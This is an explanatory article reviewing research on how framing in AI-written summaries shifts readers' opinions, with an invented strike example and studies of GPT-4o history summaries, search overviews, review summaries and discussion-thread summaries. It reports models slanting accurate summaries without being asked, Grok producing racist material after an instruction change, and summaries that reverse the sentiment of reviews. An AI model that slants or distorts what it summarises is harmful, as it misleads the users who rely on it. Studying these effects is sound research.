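# How the framing of AI-generated text affects beliefs about events, and how the integrity of information ecosystems can be measured

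## What framing is and how it can shift a reader without a false statement

Framing is presenting an event so that one interpretation stands out. A writer can do this through emphasis, omission, word choice or the assignment of blame, none of which requires a false statement. Communication scholars have studied framing for decades in newspapers, broadcasts and political speech. Framing now matters for AI systems too, because language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text) summarise the news and answer questions about past and current events, and any summary leaves out most of its source.

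### How many people get news from AI

Few people use AI for news, but the share has tripled in two years. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveyed nine countries for its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), which Simon co-wrote. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that in the six countries with earlier data, 9% of respondents use AI for news in a given week, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Many more see AI-written text without looking for it. In the week before the survey, 57% had seen an AI-generated answer in a search engine and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of a news story. The 38% who used AI to get information of any kind are also relevant, because people who ask a chatbot about a past event, such as a strike in 1919, probably wouldn't call that news.

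A larger survey found something similar. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% call them their main source. Of these users, 34% ask for summaries. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. So fewer than half of the users regularly see the article the chatbot selected from.

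Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gives a much higher figure in its *News Report 2026* (2026), in which 21% of UK adults report using AI tools for news. Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, adds that Ofcom interviewed 5,397 adults, that it had never asked the question before, and that the share among people aged 25 to 34 was 37%. The gap between 21% and 9% is mostly due to differences in the questions. Ofcom's question covers a month instead of a week, and its survey encourages people to count news they merely came across.

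### Selection and salience

Most of this research starts from a definition by the political communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that "framing essentially involves selection and salience." A communicator selects some aspects of a situation and makes them salient, which for Entman means more noticeable, more meaningful or easier to remember. The selection amounts to a frame when it promotes one or more of four things: a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement, or a remedy. In Entman's example, American foreign news reporters during the Cold War treated certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels' "atheistic aggression", and presented US support for the other side as the solution.

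Entman also argues that what a frame omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes, because readers can hardly weigh an explanation they have never encountered. He warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody. Salience depends partly on the reader, who can miss an idea the text stresses heavily and notice an obscure one that fits their existing beliefs. Detecting framing in a model's output is therefore not enough to establish its effect on people, which has to be measured separately.

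### Same facts in other words, or other facts

Researchers use the word "framing" for two different things, which the political scientist James Druckman separated. One is equivalence framing (Druckman writes "equivalency"), which *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) defines as giving people logically identical information in different words, such as 5% unemployment or 95% employment. The classic demonstration is an experiment published in 1981 by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Respondents chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 on average. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same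 programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In that group, 78% chose the second.

In emphasis framing, the speaker stresses some of the considerations that bear on a question and passes over others, and the audience forms its opinion from the ones it heard. Druckman cites research in which people tended to support more government spending on the poor when the question presented it as helping poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when the question mentioned higher taxes. Both considerations are relevant, but they give people different information about the policy.

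These two kinds of framing call for different judgments of a reader who changes their mind. A reader who makes a different choice because "200 saved" became "400 dead" is responding only to the wording. But someone who turns against a programme after hearing only about taxes may be reasoning well from the information they have. Druckman concludes that people mostly use frames competently, with isolated failures. That is reassuring about readers, but it does not help much with AI summaries, because a sensible person can still reach a lopsided view when a summary leaves out half of the relevant facts.

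AI summaries mostly involve emphasis framing, because summarising means choosing what to include. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025), which examines one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, gives an example. The human-written summary reports that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. In the model's summary, the country is "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both can fit the same facts, but the model left out the study and the names of the animals, and added the word "scandal", a judgement that a fact-checker can't settle by looking it up.

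### One strike, two accurate summaries

An invented case shows the mechanism more fully. Suppose 1,200 warehouse workers at Carrow Foods, a distributor in the town of Eastmere, strike for nine days in March. Their pay has not risen for three years. A week before the strike, the company offers 4%, and the union's leaders, who want 9%, reject it without a members' vote. The day before the strike, the company cancels a meeting with the union. During the strike, shops in the town run short of fresh food, and police arrest four strikers for blocking a gate. The strike ends when the two sides agree on a 6% pay rise.

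Summary A:

> After three years without a pay rise, 1,200 warehouse workers at Carrow Foods in Eastmere walked out in March. The company had cancelled talks with their union the day before. The strike ended after nine days, when the company agreed to raise pay by 6%.

Summary B:

> Shops in Eastmere ran short of fresh food in March during a nine-day strike at Carrow Foods. Union leaders had rejected a 4% pay offer without a vote of their members. Police arrested four strikers for blocking a gate. The union had demanded 9% and settled for 6%.

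| Where they differ | Summary A | Summary B | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Three years without a rise | Shops short of food | Emphasis |
| The workers | 1,200 people with a grievance | No number; individual strikers appear only under arrest | Emphasis, omission |
| Breakdown of talks | The company cancelled a meeting | Union leaders refused an offer without a vote | Blame |
| Missing facts | The 4% offer, the 9% demand, the absent vote, the shortages, the arrests | The pay freeze, the cancelled meeting, the number of workers | Omission |
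| Outcome | The company "agreed to raise pay" | The union "settled for 6%" | Wording |

Every sentence in both summaries is true of the case. In Entman's terms, the problem in A is stagnant pay and the cause is the employer, while the problem in B is disruption and the cause is the union's leadership. Neither summary recommends a remedy, though a reader of B might well conclude that the law should force unions to ballot their members. The last row comes close to equivalence framing, since "agreed to" and "settled for" describe the same 6%. The rest of the table is emphasis framing.

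### Three things a summary might change

An experiment on these two summaries could measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Recall is what readers remember of the event, such as how long the strike lasted or which side cancelled the meeting. Interpretation is how they understand the event, such as whom they hold responsible for the failure of the talks. Related opinion is what they think about political questions beyond the event, such as whether workers in food distribution should have the right to strike.

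A frame can change some of these and not others. A reader of B may remember every detail correctly and blame the union, yet keep the same view of strikes as before. Druckman describes a study of affirmative action in which white respondents opposed the policy whether the researchers framed it as an undeserved advantage or as reverse discrimination. Under the first frame, their opposition drew mainly on racial attitudes, and under the second, on their own interests. A study that recorded only whether they opposed the policy would have missed this change in their reasons.

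Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled earlier experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but a negligible effect on behaviour.

### Latent and prompted bias

A single summary like B is an instance of framing. If a model wrote summaries like B for many strikes, that would be slant, meaning framing that consistently favours one side. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of slant. Latent bias appears when the user asks only what happened. Prompted bias (the paper calls it "prompting bias") appears when someone instructs the model to take a side, for example by asking for an account of the Eastmere strike from a conservative point of view.

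Most earlier research on AI persuasion studied prompted bias, in which someone deliberately uses a model to persuade, through propaganda, tailored arguments or chatbots instructed to change minds. Latent bias requires no such intent, and it can reach everyone who asks the model an ordinary question.

The boundary between latent bias and instructed bias is less clear when the developer gives the instructions. Shu and colleagues mention Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which produced racist and antisemitic material after a change in its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. They discuss the case under latent bias, which makes sense from the user's side because users had not asked for a slant and could not see its source.

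### How an experiment measures the effect

To compare how A and B affect views of strikes, researchers randomly assign people to read one or the other. If they instead compared people who had already read A with people who had already read B, the answers might differ because union members had sought out A. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups similar in politics, age, education and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. A difference in the answers beyond what chance would produce must then come from the texts.

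Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to change their hypotheses, outcome measures or analysis after seeing the data. Before collecting data, they file a public plan that states all three. Without a plan, a team that asked twenty questions could report only those that showed a difference. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about one question in twenty will show a difference even if the texts have no effect.

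Studies then need a common unit for the size of an effect, since one may use a five-point scale and the next a hundred-point scale. The usual unit is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual answers. Say that readers rate the Eastmere strike from 1, wholly unjustified, to 5, wholly justified. Readers of A average 3.6, readers of B average 3.4, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.8. Then

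d = (3.6 − 3.4) / 0.8 = 0.25.

If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of A has about a 57% chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of B. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. If readers had agreed more closely and the standard deviation were 0.4, the same 0.2-point gap would give a d of 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Shu and colleagues found that factually accurate AI summaries shifted readers' opinions, with d values between 0.13 and 0.28 in magnitude.

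A small d can still be a reliable result. With 500 readers in each group, the example's gap of 0.2 points would be about four times the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups, and would be hard to dismiss. With 25 readers in each group, the same gap would be smaller than the standard error and too small to support a conclusion.

### Slant relative to what?

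The d of 0.25 only compares A with B, so it can't be used to tell which of the two is slanted or how far either is from a neutral account. Suppose a third group reads the union's own newsletter and averages 3.8. A then has a d of −0.25 compared with the newsletter, and looks like the employer's version.

One might hope to escape by comparing A with a text that has no frame, but such a text is hard to imagine. A summary that squeezed in every fact about Eastmere would still have to begin with one of them. Entman makes the corresponding point about reporters, who can follow every rule of objective journalism and still convey a dominant frame; scattering a few opposing facts through a story does not give the other interpretation equal prominence. Druckman meets the same obstacle when he asks what would count as manipulation, because to identify it one would have to know which information is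 "unbiased" and what people would prefer if they had it. (The difficulty returns on a larger scale with epistemic integrity, how well a whole information ecosystem lets people form accurate and well-founded beliefs, for which there is no agreed measure.)

Researchers therefore choose a comparison text, and their results depend on the choice. Shu and colleagues used Wikipedia, so their experiment measures how much readers' views after a model's summary differ from what they would have been after reading Wikipedia. Wikipedia is a sensible benchmark because many people would otherwise have read it, but it is not a neutral baseline. Using a control group that reads nothing mixes the effect of the frame with the effect of learning that the strike happened.

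Pastorino and Moosavi compared summaries written by models with summaries written by humans. They estimated that about 53% of the human-written summaries of political news were framed, as were 31% of those on health and science. A model that framed half of its political summaries would be doing so slightly less often than the human summarisers. The study measured only whether a summary was framed, not the direction of the frame. A model could therefore have a high framing rate but no overall slant if its frames favoured the left as often as the right.

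## Experiments with AI summaries of historical events

Shu and colleagues studied how learning about a historical event from a language model instead of Wikipedia affects people's political opinions. They used two events from American history. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, the first general strike in the United States, in which about 65,000 workers stopped work from 6 to 11 February. The strike failed. The other was a 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups that wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of ethnic minorities. Their protests led many universities to set up departments of Ethnic Studies.

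The researchers picked these two events because most Americans know little about them. Daniel Karell, the Yale sociologist who was the study's senior author, told Dolan (2026) in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that they would probably have found no effect with the 11 September 2001 attacks or the US Capitol riot, because many people already hold firm views about those. He had half expected to find no effect with the lesser-known events either. The results therefore apply to readers who previously knew little or nothing about an event.

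### Four versions of each event

The 1,912 participants, a sample built to resemble the US population, each read about both events in one of four versions, assigned at random. One version came from Wikipedia, and the other three came from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, used the same four kinds of text for the same two events and describe the preparation in more detail. They lightly edited the current Wikipedia articles to match the length of the model's summaries, taking care to keep the core information.

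For the default version, the researchers told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher and asked for a summary. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave the model questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, with the answers a liberal or a conservative would give. The model then wrote its summary from that political perspective. Anyone with access to a model's instructions could reproduce this kind of prompted bias in a few minutes. All three versions were factually accurate.

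After each text, participants gave their opinions on related present-day issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate (after the Seattle text) and whether curricula should advance social justice causes (after the text on the student protests). The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), with 3 as moderate and 4 as somewhat liberal. They then averaged each participant's scores across the two events.

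| Text | Average opinion | Cohen's d against Wikipedia | Shift among liberals | Shift among moderates | Shift among conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 | +0.205 | +0.177 | +0.190 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 | not significant | not significant | −0.173 |

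All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant in the whole sample after correction for multiple comparisons. The two events gave similar results when the researchers analysed them separately.

A shift of 0.1 points is small, equivalent to one reader in ten moving a full point to the left while the other nine don't move. By the bell-curve calculation used for the Eastmere strike, a random reader of the default summary has about a 54% chance of giving a more liberal answer than a random reader of Wikipedia, and a random reader of the liberal summary has about a 58% chance.

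Shu and colleagues describe the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as moving from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. That description is generous, since the two averages are only 0.1 apart and happen to fall on either side of 3.5, the halfway point between the two labels. They also write that latent bias moved opinions about as much as prompted bias did. This is true of the conservative text, but the liberal text had twice the effect of the default text.

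### How firm is the default effect?

The default text's effect is the most important result in the study because nobody asked GPT-4o to take a side, but it is also one of the less certain results. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 478 readers, and the effect (d = 0.14) is a little over two standard errors from zero. The data would then be compatible with a true effect from about 0.01 to 0.27. The evidence for the liberal text's effect is much stronger, at more than four standard errors from zero.

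The default summary had a significant effect across all readers, but no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The missing subgroup effects are weak evidence against the overall one, partly because the subgroups were small. If each ideological group made up a third of the sample, only about 160 people in each group read any given text. Even if the default summary really moved all three groups by the same 0.1 points, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the effect in any one group about three times in four, and in all three groups about two times in five.

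Shu and colleagues also ran Bayesian analyses, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, and report moderate support for all of the null results. Taken literally, these results contradict the main finding, because the effect on everyone is roughly the average of the effects on the three groups, and that average would be zero rather than 0.1. However, such an analysis compares "no effect" with a range of possible effects that the researchers choose beforehand. If that range includes large effects, the analysis can favor "no effect" even when the true effect is 0.1. The most sensible reading is that the default summaries probably shifted opinion slightly on average, and that the experiment was too small to show which groups' opinions changed.

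The significance tests account for variation among readers, but not among the summaries GPT-4o could have written. The default condition has only one text on the strike and one on the protests. If either text had a quirk, such as a stirring last paragraph, its effect would be mistaken for an effect of default summaries in general. Adding readers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't separate the two effects.

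### What the comparison with Wikipedia leaves open

The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether the default summary moved readers to the left, or whether the Wikipedia text moved them to the right and the summary had less effect.

The AI summaries differ from the Wikipedia text in readability as well as slant. Karell and colleagues found that the summaries had shorter sentences and scored better on two standard measures of readability. People who easily follow an account of why workers went on strike may become more sympathetic to strikes, whatever the framing. The conservative summary is evidence against this, because GPT-4o also wrote that summary and it shifted readers' views in the opposite direction.

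The strongest evidence that framing matters comes from comparing the liberal and conservative summaries with each other, without Wikipedia. The same model wrote both about the same events, yet their readers ended up 0.31 points apart, a d of about 0.4. The default summary's average was 0.10 points from the liberal one and 0.21 from the conservative one. This would suggest that GPT-4o leans somewhat liberal by default if the liberal and conservative summaries were equally far from the centre, but they may not have been.

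### Opinions about strikes, not about this strike

The experiment measured readers' opinions about strikes and curricula in general, which is related opinion in the sense used for the Eastmere strike. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), the press release for the study, says instead that the summaries led participants to express more liberal opinions "about the two events". The reported results do not cover how readers interpreted the events themselves, such as whether they thought the Seattle strikers had a just cause or whom they blamed for the strike's failure.

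Readers' interpretation of the event may well have shifted by more than 0.1 points, because a text about 1919 should affect views of 1919 before it affects views of strikes today. But a text can also influence related opinions without changing how anyone judges the event, for instance by bringing workers' rights to mind just before a question about them. This effect would probably fade fast. Since participants answered straight after reading, the experiment can't distinguish a lasting change of view from a temporary one.

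Karell told Dolan that the effects were modest but might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, though confirming this would take further research. The effects could also level off if readers learn nothing new from more summaries with the same slant.

### Would other events give the same slant?

Both events were protests by the left: a strike and a campaign for minority representation. A summary that explains what the protesters wanted will naturally sound sympathetic to them, and for these events that sympathy looks the same as liberal framing. A model with no political lean could have produced the same result if its summaries tended to favor the people at the center of an event.

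Shu and colleagues partly address this in supplementary analyses, in which GPT-4o summarised many other events of the same kind, including protests against unions and race riots directed at Black people. Summaries that sided with the main participants in these events would have been conservative or racist, but the model's default summaries still tended towards liberal framing. They also did so when the researchers replaced the instruction to act as a historian with a simpler one. These results make it less likely that the slant came from the choice of events or the historian role. The analyses covered only the texts, so they do not show that summaries of these other events would change readers' opinions.

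The meaning of "liberal" is also open to question in some of these cases. An account of a race riot that focuses on the victims would probably count as liberal framing, but few historians, whatever their politics, would write it another way. The label describes a text's political direction without establishing whether the text is unfair.

### Why the conservative text moved fewer people

The liberal summary had nearly the same effect on readers of all political leanings. The conservative summary had a significant effect only on conservatives, and the Bayesian analysis provided strong evidence that it had no effect on liberals.

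Shu and colleagues suggest that the reason may lie in the text. If GPT-4o already leans liberal, an instruction to write as a liberal fits what the model has learned, while an instruction to write as a conservative works against it and may produce a less convincing summary. A weakly written summary should have been less convincing to everyone, however. But among conservative readers, the conservative summary produced a shift of 0.173 points, almost as large as the 0.190-point shift that the liberal summary produced in the other direction.

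The other possible explanation is motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and resist information that does not. This explains why liberals ignored the conservative summary, but it does not easily explain why the liberal summary moved conservatives almost as much as it moved liberals. The theory fits both results only if liberals resist more than conservatives do, or if the liberal slant was too subtle for conservatives to notice and resist. The second seems more plausible and would be easy to test by asking readers whether they noticed a slant.

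### Readers of the AI summaries remembered more

Karell and colleagues measured recall, and found that the AI summaries beat the human-written texts by a wide margin.

Their first experiment had 193 participants after they removed seven who spent less than 30 seconds on a text of about 500 words. Everyone read about the Seattle strike, either in a summary by ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or in a text adapted from a blog post by labour historians at the University of Washington. Readers of the AI summary answered more of the factual questions correctly (d = 0.48). If scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of the AI summary has about a 63% chance of outscoring a random reader of the historians' text.

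However, the design favoured the model. Karell and colleagues had ChatGPT write five questions based on the historians' text. In a separate session, they gave it the questions and answers and asked for an overview that would let readers answer them. The historians had written their post without knowing there would be a test. The researchers acknowledge that this may be a best case for AI, though they checked that the model had not put the answers at the top.

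The second experiment removed most of this advantage. It used the four versions from the opinion study, with Wikipedia as the human-written text, and 1,912 participants. ChatGPT wrote multiple-choice questions that a reader could answer from any of the four texts, and the researchers kept three per event after checking them by hand. The gain over Wikipedia was again a d of 0.48. (The paper's account of its sample does not quite add up. It gives 1,907 participants in one place and 1,912 in another, and the exclusions it lists would leave 1,893. Little depends on this, because the results were consistent when the researchers put back everyone they had excluded for reading too fast.)

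A model that selects facts for test questions may be more likely to select those that models tend to state plainly. This would give AI summaries a small advantage even when all the texts contain the answers.

Slant did not reduce the gain in recall. Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries both outscored readers of Wikipedia, and readers of the conservative summary did slightly better than the other two AI groups. The researchers also told half of the participants whether a model or a human had written their text. Readers of the AI summaries outscored readers of Wikipedia with or without this label, and scores did not differ significantly between labelled and unlabelled groups. This result concerns memory for facts, and other experiments have tested whether labels weaken persuasion.

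The gain also appeared among both men and women and at every level of income, education and digital literacy. Black participants were the only group without a clear gain; their estimate was positive but based on just 115 people.

Other research on learning from chatbots is less favourable. Melumad and Yun ran seven experiments in which more than 10,000 participants learned about topics such as gardening, health and scams from either chatbot digests or a web search. According to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*, the chatbot users learned faster but less deeply, and offered fewer concrete facts afterwards. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, had people look up US crime rates or vaccine safety, and found that ChatGPT users learned more than people with no internet access but about as much as people using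 Google. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine.

These findings can be reconciled. Karell and colleagues gave each participant one text of the same length and asked multiple-choice questions immediately afterward, so the texts could differ only in how well they conveyed their facts. In a web search, people choose their sources and combine the information themselves, which may help them remember it. People could therefore learn more from an AI summary than from an encyclopedia article of the same length, but less than from an hour with several sources.

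The benefit also depends on the summary being accurate. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Kohno, 2026), people watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and then read an accurate or misleading AI-generated summary of it. Those who read the misleading version were much worse at recognising what they had seen. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 84% to 45%. This effect is far larger than any in the history experiments, but it came from false information about something people had watched themselves, whereas framing does not require false information.

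### How a text can teach more facts and still tilt opinion

The opinion study and the second recall experiment are very probably the same experiment, reported in two papers. They have the same events, four texts, number of participants and ethics approval number, although neither paper states that the participants are the same people. If they are, GPT-4o's default summaries left the same readers both better informed than Wikipedia did and slightly more liberal. About half of the readers whose opinions were averaged would then have known who or what had written their text.

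The design of the recall test explains why this is not a contradiction. Every question had to be answerable from all four texts, so the researchers left out any fact that appeared in one version but not in another. Omission works through those facts. The test measured only how well readers retained the information all four texts shared, whereas readers' opinions can also respond to everything else in the text.

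The two summaries of the invented Eastmere strike, for example, both give the month of the strike, its length and the size of the final pay rise, so a fair test for readers of either would ask about those three things. A reader of Summary B could answer all three correctly without learning that the company had cancelled a meeting with the union, and a reader of Summary A could do the same without learning that the union's leaders had turned down an offer without a vote. Rewriting both summaries in shorter, clearer sentences would raise scores in both groups. It might well also widen the gap in whom they blame, because clear writing makes the facts selected for each summary easier to take in.

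A high recall score does not show that a text is balanced. Someone who checked only whether the summaries were accurate and how much readers remembered would have rated all three GPT-4o versions above Wikipedia, including the two that the researchers had deliberately slanted. Karell and colleagues similarly warn, based on their results, that accurate but slanted text could be an effective way to spread selected facts to advance a political agenda.

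Replacing Wikipedia with the default summary had a larger effect on recall (d = 0.48) than on related opinion (d = 0.14). A person who wants to know what happened in Seattle in 1919 might accept the shift in opinion in exchange for better recall. The drawback is harder to judge than the benefit, because readers notice when a text is clear but may have no way of noticing that it left something out.

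### Newer models

GPT-4o is an old model, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of either experiment with a model from 2026. A newer model's slant could differ in size or direction. Shu and colleagues expect latent bias to vary between models, depending on the training data and on the later training that shapes a model's behaviour.

The closest recent evidence is about news, and it covers only the texts, not their effect on readers. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with AI browsers' summaries of them, and found that the summaries were less slanted overall but shifted left on some topics. Among politically neutral articles on gender and diversity, 14% received a left-leaning summary and 3% a right-leaning one. For immigration, the figures were 10% and 2%.

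When a browser summarises an article, the source text limits how far the summary can stray. But GPT-4o had to choose what to include about the Seattle strike, as chatbots do when most people ask them about history. Low slant in news summaries is therefore weak evidence of low slant in answers about the past. Shu and colleagues have made their data and analysis code public, so a team testing a current model would mainly need new summaries, preferably several per event, and new readers.

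## Experiments with AI summaries in search, news, discussion threads and reviews

In the history experiments, each participant read a text on its own. Many AI summaries instead appear next to the material they summarise, such as the links in a search engine, the customer reviews in an online shop or the comments on a social network. The largest test so far found clear effects from slanted summaries, even though readers can check this kind of summary against its sources on the same page.

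### A one-sided summary on a balanced page

For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues recruited 2,004 US adults in April 2025, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. They showed each participant a mock search page for a query such as "what should I know about raw milk?" The other topics were water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Every page on a topic listed the same twelve results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms, and four were neutral, such as a definition of pasteurisation. The links were fictitious and participants couldn't click on them.

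About a fifth of the participants saw only the search results. The rest also saw a 100-word "AI Overview" at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, prompted to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Participants then used six-point scales to rate the practice itself (whether drinking raw milk is good or bad, harmful or beneficial, foolish or wise), how likely they were to do it, and a related policy.

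| Outcome | Average, no summary | Average, benefit summary | Average, harm summary | d, benefit summary | d, harm summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the practice | 3.43 | 3.81 | 3.05 | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to do it | 3.45 | 3.59 | 3.10 | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Policy score | 2.18 | 2.25 | 1.84 | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Attitudes moved by about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. That is nearly twice the effect of GPT-4o's default history summaries on opinion (d = 0.14) and close to the effect of its liberal summaries (d = 0.28).

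Participants rated policies that restrict the practice, such as limits on the sale of raw milk. Reading about harms should have raised their policy scores, but the scores fell. Xu and colleagues describe the change as a move towards the summary's position, which makes sense only if they reversed the scale, so that a low score means support for restrictions. If so, people who saw no summary already favoured restrictions quite strongly, and the benefit summaries didn't move them the other way, although there was plenty of room to do so.

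Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries influenced all three outcomes. However, their main test covers both kinds of summary together, so it can be significant when only one kind has an effect, as seems to have happened with intentions and policy support. They had preregistered a different test, and they explain the change. The difference between the effects of harm and benefit summaries on policy support was also not significant (p = 0.10), so the study does not establish that only harm summaries affect it.

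### Framing or added information?

Comparing a page that has a summary with one that doesn't can't isolate the effect of framing, because the summary also adds text, repeats some of the results and arranges them in a list under subheadings.

Xu and colleagues argue that their summaries added no information, because GPT-4o worked only from results that the control group could also see. But the control group spent an average of 86 seconds on a page with twelve results, so many people presumably skipped some. The harm summary's mention of kidney failure was new information to anyone who had skipped the result about it.

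A third kind of summary, covering benefits and harms equally at the same length, would have helped to isolate the effect of one-sidedness. If attitudes had stayed at 3.43 after reading it, the one-sidedness of the other summaries would explain the shifts they produced. The next best evidence comes from comparing the benefit and harm summaries, as with the liberal and conservative history summaries. The same model wrote both from the same results, in the same format. Their readers ended up 0.76 points apart, a d of about 0.5, and this gap must come from what each summary selected. Readers may have given more weight to points they had already seen, or learned points they would otherwise have missed.

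Some of the material was also false, and the researchers debriefed the participants who had seen it. For those pages, the effect of framing is mixed with the effect of misinformation.

The experiment provides limited evidence on beliefs about events, because topics such as raw milk don't require readers to judge who caused something or which side cancelled a meeting. The researchers also didn't test recall. The attitude questions were about what the text described, so they are closer to interpretation than to the related opinions that Shu and colleagues measured. Policy support is closer to a related opinion, and the effects on it were smaller or absent.

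Benefit summaries had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic. This does match the history research, since it fits Karell's reason for choosing obscure events. But familiarity made no such difference to the effect of harm summaries on attitudes. Participants also rated their familiarity only after seeing the page, so the summary may have influenced their ratings.

### Top of the page and first in time

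Search engines usually put the AI summary first, and Xu and colleagues found that this position strengthened the summary's effect on attitudes. Attitudes averaged 3.89 when benefit summaries were at the top of the page and 3.74 when they were in the middle. For harm summaries, the averages were 2.92 and 3.17. Only the difference for harm summaries was significant on its own, and position had no reliable effect on intentions or policy support. Even with the summary in the middle, attitudes differed from the control group's by about 0.3 points, so moving a slanted summary down the page would probably reduce its influence without removing it.

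People can start reading anywhere on a page, so position doesn't determine what they read first. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, controlled the reading order. Their 278 US participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and rubbish bags for a friend. For each product, they saw the description, then either an Amazon-style AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews, and then the other. They rated the product after every step.

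The order in which people read the AI summary and the reviews mattered more than anything else Wang and colleagues varied. Whichever source people read first anchored their judgement, and only the reviews could shift a judgement that was already anchored. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. The researchers had predicted that people would side with the summary when it conflicted with the reviews, but people sided more with the reviews.

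This mildly supports the idea that sources on the same page can correct a summary. But the experiment had everyone read the reviews, while many shoppers presumably read the summary so they don't have to.

Negative summaries also had more effect than positive ones, which resembles Xu and colleagues' results for intentions and policy. The negative camera summary was a real positive one with its claims reversed, so it described the autofocus as slow instead of fast. The experiment therefore measured the influence of contradictory claims about a product, a much cruder manipulation than choosing between two true accounts of a strike.

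### Summaries that reverse a review

Models sometimes make such reversals without being instructed to. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that summaries changed the sentiment of the source text in about 26% of cases. To test the effect on buyers, the researchers selected examples with extreme changes, such as a negative review with a positive summary, and had 70 people read either the original reviews or the summaries for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios (UC San Diego, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*). Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for readers of the original reviews (Live Science, *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*).

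Alessa and colleagues describe people as "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the summaries raised the share of intended purchases by about 60%. Converted to Cohen's d, the effect is between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the method, which is much larger than any other effect of AI text on opinion or attitudes described so far.

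Most of the 31-point effect comes from the choice of examples. Only about 26% of the summaries changed the sentiment. If only those summaries affected purchases, and each raised them by the full 31 points, the average effect would be about 8 points. The true average is probably lower, because many of the changes must have been milder than the chosen examples, and some would have made people less likely to buy.

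Participants also only said whether they would buy, in a setting the researchers call low-stakes. Neither UC San Diego nor Live Science mentions any payment that depended on choosing well, so participants may have had little reason to read critically. The paper that Alessa and colleagues submitted for review in July 2025 had no human participants, and they first reported a pilot study of decisions in their reply to the reviewers.

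The models tested ranged from small open ones to GPT-3.5-turbo, and all were well behind the best systems of the time. Current models may produce fewer positive summaries of negative reviews, but there is no obvious reason why the ones they do produce would be less persuasive.

### Summaries of what other people think

A summary of a discussion thread has to convey both the views and how many people hold each one. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this with 144 participants, who read simulated threads on political topics. One was a percentage breakdown of how many commenters agreed and disagreed, and the other was a narrative summary of the discussion in prose. According to the CHI 2026 map's online review of the paper, also titled *Narratives and Perspectives*, the participants were in the US, and GPT-4.5 wrote the six Reddit-style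 threads, which varied in tone between civil and toxic.

Percentage breakdowns made participants conform more to the majority than reading the comments alone did. Narrative summaries made polarised threads look balanced, and participants who read them changed their opinions less.

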